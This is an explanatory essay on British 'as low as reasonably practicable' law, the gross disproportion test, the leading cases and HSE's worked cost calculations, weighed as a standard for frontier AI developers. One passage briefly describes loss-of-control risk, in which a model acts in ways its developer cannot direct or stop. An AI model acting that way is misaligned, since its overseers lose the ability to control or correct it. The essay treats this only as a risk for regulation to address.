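# ALARP, "so far as is reasonably practicable" and gross disproportion as standards for AI risk

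## What do ALARP, SFAIRP and gross disproportion mean, and why are they raised for AI?

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British health and safety law, anyone who creates a risk at work is expected to reduce it to this level. Statutes mostly use a different phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, treats the two as the same test, and its *ALARP "at a glance"* says that only people drafting formal legal documents need to distinguish them. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about the roof and sides of a road in a mine. It requires a person with a safety duty to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Some proposals would now hold the developers of the most capable AI models to the same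 standard.

Suppose a factory owner is considering an extra guard for a metal press that already has the standard one. Each year, the operator has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal accident and a 1 in 100 chance of an injury that causes a week or more off work. The extra guard would remove both risks and last ten years. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost to society, in 2025 prices, at £2,264,000 for a fatal injury and £45,600 for an injury with seven or more days' absence. Removing the risk of death is therefore worth about £113 a year (£2,264,000 divided by 20,000), and removing the risk of injury £456 a year. Over ten years, the total is roughly £5,700.

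The owner must fit the guard if it costs £1,000. If it costs £400,000 because the whole production line would need rebuilding, the cost is seventy times the benefit and the owner may lawfully do without it. At £9,000, the guard costs about 1.6 times what it saves, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the British test, the owner would probably still have to buy it, because the rules of thumb in two of HSE's specialist divisions allow costs of between two and ten times the benefits.

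That multiple is called the disproportion factor. A measure's cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds the safety benefit multiplied by this factor. HSE has no formula for the factor but holds that it should rise with the risk. The cost is called the sacrifice, and it covers the money, time and trouble that the measure demands. If the new guard slows the press, HSE lets the owner count the lost output. The owner cannot argue that the firm can't afford the guard, because HSE ignores a firm's size and finances when it judges what is reasonably practicable.

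According to HSE, spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. The presumption in every case is that the measure will be put in place, and anyone who wants to leave it out must justify doing so.

### Law that sets the goal and leaves the means open

The owner does this reasoning, and an inspector only checks it, because of a choice Parliament made in the 1970s. A committee under Lord Robens had reviewed how Britain regulated risks at work. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the committee concluded that ever more regulations and inspectors could not secure safety, and that the main responsibility should lie with the people who create the risks and those who work with them. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974,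 which followed, is goal-setting law. It sets the required result, and the duty holder (the person or organisation with the legal duty) decides how to achieve it and must be able to justify that decision.

The Act's most relevant general duties here are in sections 2 and 3. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. Section 3 requires employers to run their undertakings so that they do not expose other people who may be affected, such as visitors, contractors' staff or a family living beside a chemical works, to risks to their health or safety. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". Without such a qualification nobody could comply, because nobody can guarantee absolute safety. For an AI developer, a duty like section 3 would matter more, because few of the people a model might harm are the developer's employees.

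The freedom to choose the means has limits. HSE notes that the law sets specific requirements for some high-risk work, and that certain activities cannot begin without HSE's consent.

In practice most duty holders never do a sum like the one above. They follow relevant good practice, meaning the controls that HSE accepts as meeting the legal duty for a given hazard, usually after discussion with employers, trade unions and others. A duty holder who prefers another method must show that it works at least as well, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* rules out using cost as an argument against good practice. (Hence the *extra* guard in the example. No calculation would excuse leaving off the standard one.)

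Good practice in this sense is different from common practice. Every firm in an industry may follow a practice that still falls short of the law, and a few firms' unusually strict precautions do not bind the rest until HSE has evaluated and recognised them. Both points matter for an industry of a handful of companies that each write their own safety policy.

Where a technology is too new to have much good practice, the duty holder follows what there is and then works from first principles, asking what more could be done and what sacrifice that would require. Common sense is often enough to decide. When it isn't, the duty holder may need a formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts risk and sacrifice into money because HSE likens comparing them directly to comparing apples and pears. The result only informs the judgement. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says the detailed ALARP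 guidance is meant for unusual work without established good practice, or for work that carries a risk of disaster, such as petrochemical and nuclear installations. Advanced AI arguably fits both descriptions, which largely explains why people propose this test for it.

### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. Risk combines the chance of that harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after safety measures are in place, and under ALARP it is almost never zero. HSE says that accidents will sometimes happen even when a duty holder has done everything the law requires, and that the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity. If several options pass the cost test, the duty holder should choose the one that leaves the least residual risk, even if a cheaper one leaves only slightly more.

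Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one exposed person. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many. Two groups of 10,000 people can face the same individual risk but different societal risks. Suppose the first group lives around a plant that has a one in a million chance each year of exploding and killing them all. The second group is scattered across the country, and each person has a one in a million yearly chance of dying because of a faulty boiler. The expected number of deaths is also the same in both groups, one every hundred years on average. But only the plant poses a societal risk, because one explosion would kill all 10,000 people.

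HSE holds that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect this difference, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. The courts have given no guidance on this. The issue matters a good deal for AI, where the worry is mostly about rare events with very many victims.

A tolerability limit is a level of risk above which an activity is not allowed except in exceptional circumstances, however much reducing the risk would cost. For workers, HSE suggests a limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas *accepting* a risk means taking it pretty well as it is. The duty to reduce risk applies mainly to risks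 that people tolerate but do not accept.

These ideas are old but still in force. In June 2025 HSE described its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors as historical and under review, but said it had no intention of changing the tolerability principles.

The value of preventing a fatality causes more offence than the other terms, largely because people mistake it for the price of a life. It is the sum officials assign to many small risk reductions that together are expected to prevent one death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £1 million, and on average one of them would be saved. HSE used this reasoning to explain its £1 million figure in 2001, and it warns against confusing the figure with compensation for a real person's death. The £2,264,000 in the guard example is a current value of preventing a fatality.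 About £1.7 million of it represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output.

### Frontier models and the harm they might do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The developer designs and trains it, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Sometimes these are the same company. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call a risk catastrophic if it could cause harm on an extremely large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order.

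Two kinds of danger dominate the discussion of AI risk. One is misuse, where someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, for example, or break into the computer systems that a hospital or power grid depends on. The other is loss of control, where a model acts in ways that its developer cannot direct or stop. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues cited existing systems that helped with cyberattacks, but treated help with biological weapons and hard-to-control models as problems for future systems. Capabilities have advanced a long way since then, so their assessment is out of date, but the division between misuse and loss of control still holds.

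They propose that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method is routine in nuclear power and aviation. Part of its appeal for AI, as with goal-setting law, is that developers can use whatever methods suit a particular system, so the requirement does not become outdated each time the technology changes. The reader of a safety case is also supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, much as the British test makes the duty holder justify omitting a precaution. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and hard for outsiders to check.

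A safety case still needs a standard for what counts as "safe enough", and ALARP could provide one. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is 1 in 10 million or higher. A developer whose risk fell below that threshold would need to do nothing more, but ALARP would also require it to ask whether a further safeguard was available at a cost not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE can already require hazardous industries to answer this kind of question in the safety cases they submit. The requirement is attractive for AI because any fixed number would be hard to defend, and because a developer should not be able to use one to justify forgoing a cheap and effective safeguard.

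The difficulty lies in making the comparison that the *Edwards* judgment requires, with the risk on one scale and the sacrifice on the other. A mine owner can inspect a roof, look up past falls and get a price for timber props. But even the case for a factory guard depends on the risk estimate. If the operator's yearly chance of death were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, the guard would be worth about £15,900, well above its £9,000 price. HSE addresses such doubts through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds, and expects duty holders to lean towards caution. But it also notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences.

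For frontier models, both the risk and the sacrifice needed to reduce it are deeply uncertain. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, and no settled way to turn a model's test results into a yearly probability of disaster. A developer can work out the cost of a filter or a team of testers, but what it loses by holding a model back for six months depends on rivals, customers and discoveries that nobody can foresee. It is therefore unclear whether a developer can decide what to do using a test made for mine roofs, which assumes that someone can weigh the risk against the sacrifice.

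## What did the courts decide that the test requires?

The test comes from a compensation claim by a miner's widow. Her husband, Joseph Edwards, was a timberman at Marine Colliery, where he propped up roofs and walls. He was walking along an underground road when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, and the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, had not lined it or supported it with timber. The wall contained a hidden "glassy slant", in this case a fossilised tree, whose slippery surface did not bind to the material around it.

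Section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the roof and sides of every travelling road to be secure. According to a law-report summary, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), sections 49 and 102(8) together imposed an absolute duty. The owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Because the side of the road had fallen, the Board had to prove this defence, and Mrs Edwards did not have to show that anyone had been careless.

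The Board argued that the wall had looked firm, with no sign of a defect. It added that if this road needed support, so did every other road in every mine, at prohibitive cost. In March 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected the defence. According to Wikipedia's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, only the roads that needed support had to have it, and the Board had never worked out which ones did.

The judges in *Edwards* could not have compared the price of the timber with the danger to the miners, though such accounts can give that impression. In the health and safety magazine SHP, the lawyers Elliott and Appleby point out that Lord Justice Asquith found too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice. They conclude that the court never used the gross disproportion test. That goes a little far, since the test defined what the Board had to prove and the Board failed to prove it. But they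 are right that the case contains no worked example of the comparison. It establishes that a duty holder who cannot produce the comparison loses, but leaves open how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

Wikipedia also credits *Edwards* with the rule that a company's size and wealth are irrelevant. *R v Howe and Son* (1999), a sentencing case, is a clearer authority for that rule. The Court of Appeal reasoned that employees of small firms would otherwise face greater danger than employees of large ones.

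### Tucker's weighing and Asquith's scales

Lawyers often quote two passages from *Edwards* as if they were one. Lord Justice Tucker said that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count, but he set no threshold. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice those measures require, and escapes liability only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk is "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

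Suppose two precautions each cost five times what they save, one against a minor hazard and the other against a grave one. Asquith's ratio is the same for both. On Tucker's approach, the owner might have to pay for the precaution against the grave hazard but not the other. HSE takes the threshold from Asquith and, from Tucker, the idea that the disproportion factor should rise with the risk. It concedes that no authoritative case law supports a rising factor.

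Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, writes that the third judge, Lord Justice Singleton, considered a stricter test under which an owner must do everything physically possible. Gilles says all three judges eventually accepted an older test from Lord Atkin. That test excused owners from precautions of disproportionate cost, and Asquith added the word "gross".

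HSE's quotation from Asquith leaves out the next sentence, which Bampton includes in *ALARP*. Under that sentence, the owner must make the computation at "a point of time anterior to the accident", because the owner has to choose a precaution without knowing whether the wall will fall. After a death, the danger looks obvious and almost any prop looks cheap, while an owner facing a claim has reason to exaggerate what the props would have cost. Fixing the computation before the accident guards against both distortions. For an AI developer, this would mean doing the analysis before releasing a model, using what it knew or could have found out by then.

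### When a precaution was not reasonably practicable

Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, a mine owner won a case over a miner killed by a roof fall. The roof fell because of "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. The heading of the official law report, ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), records that the mine relied on a system of tapping and did no propping. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

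The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Lord Mance later summarised its reasons in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Lord Reid had relied on four facts: the danger was very rare, propping would have involved considerable but not prohibitive trouble and expense, the props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they would have created a false sense of security.

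A hidden defect caused the fall in both cases, but the Coal Board lost and Gotham won because the evidence differed. In *Marshall* the judges could say how rare the danger was, what propping would involve and how well it would work, whereas the Coal Board had offered little more than the claim that supporting every road would cost too much. Effectiveness matters because, if props would stop only one fall in five, the owner should weigh their full cost against a fifth of the risk.

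*Marshall* also made the formula less rigid. Lord Reid said that a practicable precaution must be taken unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice was enough to decide the question. According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion", and three preferred the older test, which required only that the sacrifice be disproportionate to the risk.

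Lord Tucker, who had also sat in *Edwards*, set a limit on the duty that bears on rare catastrophes. He said a mine owner did not have to secure the roof against an earthquake or an atom bomb, but did have to secure it against all the known geological hazards of mining. Slickenside was a known hazard, so its rarity did not exempt it from the duty. Rarity counted only when the judges asked whether propping the roof was worth it.

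### Who has to prove what

*Edwards* and *Marshall* were claims for damages. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is enforced through the criminal courts, and its general duties give injured people no right to sue. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older civil cases still influence how people understand the phrase.

In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968), a majority of the House of Lords held that an employer sued under the Factories Act 1961 must plead and prove that making the workplace safe was not reasonably practicable. Section 40 of the 1974 Act applies the same rule to prosecutions, so the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This is unusual in criminal law, where the prosecution normally bears the burden of proof.

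In *R v Davies* (2002), a convicted employer argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal upheld the section. It reasoned, among other things, that someone who chooses to run a business and controls its risks can fairly be asked to show why more was not reasonably practicable. At the time, a breach of the general duties carried only a fine. Since 2009, as Elliott and Appleby note, courts have also been able to imprison convicted individuals for up to two years. (The "reasonably practicable" qualification itself survived a separate challenge from the European Commission in 2007.)

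In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution must identify and prove the particular acts and omissions that amounted to the breach, such as failing to fit a guard or use a better procedure. Lord Hope, speaking for the House, held that sections 2 and 3 describe "a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". Once the prosecution shows that the employer did not achieve the result, the employer is guilty unless it proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

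A breach of section 3 does not require anyone to have been hurt. HSE cites a 1993 case against the Science Museum in which the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in that section means the possibility of danger. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope added that the Act covers only material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones.

If a similar law covered frontier models, much of the argument would probably be about that limit, because a developer could say that a predicted catastrophe was fanciful. But if the court found the risk material, every gap in the evidence about further safeguards would count against the developer, as missing evidence did against the Coal Board.

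### How firm is "gross"?

HSE says the courts have given little guidance on what it means to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The most important later guidance came in *Baker*, which made the law less certain.

Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where for 18 years, until 1989, she was exposed to noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over the working day. It slightly damaged her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 had set the limit at 90 decibels, while warning that this would not protect everyone. She claimed under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal found in her favour. Lady Justice Smith held that what an official body considered acceptable was irrelevant to the statutory duty, and that an employer could omit a precaution only if there was "at least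 a substantial disproportion" between its burden and the risk.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three to two. In the lead judgment, Lord Mance called the requirement of substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that required only what was reasonably practicable. Elliott and Appleby present this as his verdict on gross disproportion, but he was criticising Smith's milder wording. Since he rejected "substantial", he is unlikely to have accepted "gross".

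His remark still does not bind later courts, because the employers did not need the defence of reasonable practicability. The majority decided that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and that a factory which complied with the 1972 code had been safe by those standards. Lord Mance said that the question of reasonable practicability therefore did not strictly arise. The defence would have failed under a test of either simple or gross disproportion, because the trial judge had found no time at which cost was a good reason for not offering ear protection.

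No other judge clearly rejected the gross disproportion test. Lord Dyson, in the majority, adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the one containing it, and he quoted Tucker's passage from *Edwards* with approval. Lord Saville briefly agreed with both Lord Dyson and the judge who made the remark. Lord Kerr, dissenting, said that the employer must establish gross disproportion and quoted Asquith. Lord Clarke, also dissenting, agreed with him.

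Lord Mance's comments on negligence may matter more in the long run, because Lord Dyson did adopt them. Lord Mance thought that what counts as reasonably practicable must "very largely reflect" what negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness, requires. Lord Dyson saw two clear differences: under the statute the employer has the burden of proof, and a breach is a crime. Treating the two standards as similar would weaken the bias towards safety but not necessarily remove it, because Gilles found that English judges in negligence cases often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately, and not just marginally, greater than its benefit. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, by one of Mrs Baker's barristers, interprets the decision in roughly this way, as requiring a disproportion but not a gross one.

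Elliott and Appleby would go much further. They argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil wrong, so criminal law should demand less spending. They would value a prevented death at £1.5 million in civil claims, the Department for Transport's figure when they wrote, and at about £0.5 million in prosecutions. With a disproportion factor of three, HSE's approach would demand up to £4.5 million, nine times their figure for prosecutions. Their reasoning depends on the prosecution having to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the precaution was worth its cost, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the article that the employer has to prove what was reasonably practicable. Under that rule, doubt about the figures should increase the required spending.

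HSE still says the disproportion must always be gross. That is a defensible reading of *Edwards*, which no later court has overruled, but a developer with good lawyers could contest it.

*Baker* also limits how far a company can rely on an official code. The court held that the average employer could rely on the 90-decibel limit until the end of the 1980s, but that two large companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, should have acted by the start of 1985. By early 1983 they understood that lower levels were damaging some workers' hearing. Lord Dyson added that a code may give no defence if heavy lobbying has lowered its standards or if it no longer reflects current science. Frontier developers would often be in the same position as Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, since they tend to know more about their models than the people who write the guidance.

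### Are SFAIRP and ALARP the same test?

HSE treats ALARP and SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable") as the same test. Some safety engineers, particularly in Australia, disagree. They argue that in practice an analyst applying ALARP starts with the hazard, estimates the risk, compares it with a target and stops once the risk is low enough. Under SFAIRP, as they understand it, the duty holder starts by listing every possible precaution and must justify each one it leaves out.

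The two procedures can give different answers. If a plant has a target of one death in a million years and an estimated risk of one in two million, an analyst working to the target would stop there, even if a £50 valve would halve the risk. Someone working through the precautions would fit the valve, but so would anyone following HSE's own account of ALARP, which rules out a measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate. The engineers' complaint is therefore better aimed at analysts who think meeting a target fulfils the duty than at ALARP as HSE defines it.

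The statutory wording does not fully prevent that habit either. Lord Dyson said in *Baker* that a responsible body's view that a level of risk is acceptable is likely to be "cogent evidence" that an employer can reasonably disregard that risk. He was discussing "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase that the engineers regard as stricter. A regulator that declared some level of AI risk acceptable could therefore weaken the duty to reduce risk below that level, whichever phrase Parliament had used.

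## How does HSE apply the test, step by step and in numbers?

HSE has published figures for the levels of risk it regards as unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A duty holder still has to weigh risk against sacrifice, and uses the figures to find out how thorough that weighing must be and whether the activity can go ahead at all.

The figures originated in the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risks from nuclear power. He thought that the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, and that the public had too little information to understand how the regulator worked. HSE responded with its 1988 paper on nuclear power stations. When HSE revised the paper in 1992, it noted that the approach was spreading to other major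 industrial risks, and in 2001 it presented the same framework as applicable in principle to any hazard.

### Listing the hazards and comparing them with the limits

A duty holder begins by listing hazards, which HSE expects to include reasonably foreseeable causes of harm and some unlikely ones with severe consequences. Most employers can ignore earthquakes, but a chemical works may have to consider them because a severe one could set off a greater disaster. The assessment must cover the whole system, since dividing a large risk by location or by hour can make it look trivial. It also uses hypothetical people, such as a worker who spends exactly forty hours a week with the hazard, or a child who never leaves the house nearest the site.

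A large chemical site may have too many possible accidents to analyse each one fully. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites under the major accident regulations and since withdrawn, describes how some operators dealt with this. They identified every possible major accident, picked a representative subset, and estimated how often each one would happen and how many people it would kill. Then they looked for further precautions, starting with the most frequent accidents in each band of severity.

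HSE next compares the risk with its limits, which it draws as a triangle with three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. This region starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear the risk "in the wider interest of society". In the bottom region, below 1 in a million per year for either group, the risk is broadly acceptable. A risk between these two regions is tolerable only if the duty holder has assessed it properly, has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable and keeps it under review.

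An annual risk of death of one in a million is very small compared with the other risks people run. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any given year is about 1 in 100, ten thousand times as high. HSE usually asks for nothing further when the risk is below one in a million, but the law still requires duty holders to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

The upper limits seldom affect decisions, because workers' risks are usually far below them. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, a twentieth of the limit for workers, and HSE puts the average British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident below 1 in 100,000. Public concern also tends to prompt action before a risk reaches the limit for individuals. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing commercial providers of certain adventure activities,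 although the historic risk of death was low.

For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE proposes a separate criterion, under which the risk is intolerable if a single major industrial activity has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. HSE derived this limit from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to the surrounding population, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on what politicians accepted in one place rather than on a theory of how much risk people ought to bear.

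To apply the criterion to other death tolls, the withdrawn HSE guidance assumes that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the rise in deaths. An accident that kills 500 or more would therefore be intolerable if its frequency exceeded 1 in 50,000 a year. But HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Under the chemical sites guidance, inspectors also did not force operators to reduce a purely societal risk. Operators were expected to adopt low-cost measures voluntarily.

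### Good practice first, then everything else

Whatever the level of risk, the duty holder must first put relevant good practice in place. HSE looks for it in prescriptive legislation, approved codes of practice and government guidance. It also considers technical standards and guidance from trade or professional bodies if they have gained general acceptance. HSE assumes that whoever adopted the practice balanced cost and risk correctly at the time, so the duty holder can rely on it instead of doing the calculation, but only until the practice is out of date.

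Good practice applies however brief the exposure. If it requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if it will run for only ten minutes. A calculation based on those ten minutes would almost certainly show that the guard was not worth fitting, but HSE does not allow the duty holder to make that calculation.

For large hazards, good practice may cover only part of the risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, warned that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. The operator then has to go beyond good practice, and the withdrawn guidance for chemical sites reduces this task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

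The operator answers the first question by drawing up a systematic list of possible measures. HSE thought only a minority of operators would find nothing left to do short of closing the plant. It commissioned a database of measures so that inspectors could check for any an operator had missed. The second question can often be answered with engineering judgement. When it can't, the operator has to quantify the comparison.

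### The formula and the disproportion factor

The duty holder must take a measure unless

**cost > disproportion factor × benefit**

where, for a risk of death,

**benefit = fall in yearly probability × deaths prevented × value of preventing a fatality × years the measure lasts**

The duty holder adds the value of any injuries, illness and other relevant harm avoided, then deducts any of the same hazard that the measure moves onto other people. In HSE's example, a fan clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them into the street, so the added risk to passers-by reduces the benefit counted for the workers.

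Industry often rearranges the formula to give a cost per death prevented. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, divides the yearly cost of a measure by the fall in expected casualties and compares the result with the official value. Suppose protective slabs over a stretch of pipe would cost £40,000 a year and cut expected casualties from 0.005 to 0.001 a year. Each casualty prevented would cost £10 million. UKOPA adjusts HSE's 2001 figure for inflation to get a minimum value of £2.5 million, so the ratio is 4. This is below the factor of 10 that UKOPA recommends, so the operator would have to lay the slabs.

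The factor is the least settled part of the formula. The usual starting point is HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which HSE summarises as a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Neither HSE nor the nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has ever turned these figures into an algorithm, though ONR still starts from the inquiry's factor of 10 for high risks, according to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

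HSE's other documents do not quite agree on the factor. The withdrawn HSE note for inspectors set it at 1 or perhaps 2 for risks that are nearly broadly acceptable, and "at least 10" for risks on the border of the unacceptable region. The cost-benefit checklist, which is still in force, says that a factor above 10 is unlikely even for an explosion that could kill twenty people. UKOPA uses a factor of 10 for every risk, which avoids this disagreement but treats a moderate risk like a grave one.

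Below the 1 in a million line, the withdrawn HSE guidance for chemical sites effectively set the factor at zero if the operator followed good practice. It added only that operators should at least consider obvious and cheap measures. This approach is close to the habit of stopping at a target, which Australian safety engineers object to, and is hard to reconcile with HSE's own position that the duty continues below the line.

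Economists discount future costs and benefits because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and pay costs later. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year, but health and safety benefits at an effective rate of only 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. It assumes that the value of preventing a fatality rises with income by about 2% a year, which cancels out that much of the discount. A safety benefit of £100,000 that arrives in thirty years is worth about £64,000 today at 1.5%, but only £36,000 at 3.5%.

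The 3.5% discount rate comes from HM Treasury, whose *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* applies it to proposals lasting up to thirty years. The rate may soon change. A news report carried by WDEZ before the October 2026 budget said the government planned to lower it, and the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018) lists changes to the discount rate for transport appraisal due in December 2026.

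### Choosing between measures

Suppose a warehouse full of flammable chemicals has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fire that kills ten people. The owner expects to use it for another twenty years. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 for each death prevented, without discounting, eliminating the risk would be worth £45,280. Sprinklers would halve the risk for £20,000. Rebuilding the store in separate compartments would cut it by 90% for £250,000.

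HSE compares each option with the present situation. The sprinklers cost less than their benefit of £22,640, and the rebuild costs about six times its benefit of £40,752. With a disproportion factor of 10, neither cost is grossly disproportionate, so both options are reasonably practicable. The owner must choose the rebuild because it leaves the lowest residual risk.

An economist would compare the options with each other. Moving from sprinklers to a rebuild costs an extra £230,000 and adds £18,112 of safety benefit, a ratio of nearly thirteen. That exceeds the disproportion factor, so the economist would choose the sprinklers. HSE's choice of baseline therefore makes the test stricter wherever a cheap partial measure exists.

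The order in which the owner makes improvements therefore also matters. If the owner had fitted the sprinklers last year, they would be part of the present situation, and the rebuild would now cost almost fourteen times the benefit it added, so the owner could argue that it was no longer reasonably practicable. On these figures, a firm that improves its safety in small steps may lawfully end up with more risk than one that has done nothing yet and has to choose between all the options at once.

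A new installation has no present situation to compare with, so the duty holder starts from a design already known to be reasonably practicable, usually one that follows good practice, and asks what could be added. A new plant may have to meet a higher standard than an old one, because adding equipment to an existing plant costs more, can itself be dangerous, and the benefits last for fewer years.

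The duty holder has to repeat the test as circumstances change. A technology that was too expensive five years ago may now be cheap, or research may show that a hazard is worse than previously thought. HSE also allows a duty holder to relax a control if the remaining measures still keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

### HSE's exploding plant

In one example in its checklist, HSE works out how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of its chemical plant exploding. The plant will operate for 25 years, and its chance of exploding is about 1 in 100,000 each year.

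| Outcome | People affected | Value per person (2003 prices) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total is small for such a large disaster because the disaster is so unlikely. The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is 0.005. HSE then multiplies the total by 10 because the consequences would be so bad, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

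The prices are more than twenty years old. HSE now uses £2,264,000 for a fatal injury. At that value, the deaths alone come to £11,320, which gives a ceiling of £113,200. HSE has since changed its injury categories, which rules out updating the other lines in the same way. If the injury values had risen in step with the value for deaths, the total benefit would be about £15,700 and the ceiling about £157,000.

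A factor of 10 is high for a plant whose risk is this far below the intolerable level. Even someone certain to die in the explosion would face a yearly risk of only 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit for the public. If the Canvey Island criterion is scaled down to twenty deaths, an accident becomes intolerable at about 1 in 2,000 a year, and this explosion is fifty times less likely than that. The withdrawn note for inspectors reserved a factor of 10 for risks on the border of the unacceptable region. In the checklist, the number of people who could die at once is enough to justify that factor.

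HSE calls the calculation a coarse screening method. It can show that a £5,000 valve is obviously required and that a £5 million rebuild probably isn't. It is much less conclusive near the ceiling, because HSE accepts that the inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. On the original figures, a £200,000 measure would exceed the ceiling, but not by enough to show convincingly that it fails the test.

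The method cannot start without a usable probability. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to sabotage or theft at nuclear sites because it does not think the deliberate actions of an intelligent adversary can be estimated like an equipment failure. It instead judges security by the current threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the target, and the harm that could follow.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the Hand formula

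An ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of one. It recommends the option whose benefits exceed its costs by the most, regardless of who benefits and who pays. In the warehouse example, it would favour the sprinklers, which are worth £2,640 more than they cost, and reject the rebuild. Government departments are supposed to assess their own safety spending in roughly this way. *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance*, the Treasury's guide for them, says that consistent values should increase safety measures in some areas and curb them in others, "where the benefits are not justified by the costs".

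HSE's framework draws on three approaches to regulating risk. Its upper limits come from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever it costs. Below those limits, it uses cost-benefit analysis with a deliberate bias towards safety. Good practice resembles the third approach, which demands the best available controls regardless of cost. HSE thinks each approach fails when used alone. For example, cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person, and requiring the best technology everywhere would mean making furniture factories as clean as factories that produce medicines.

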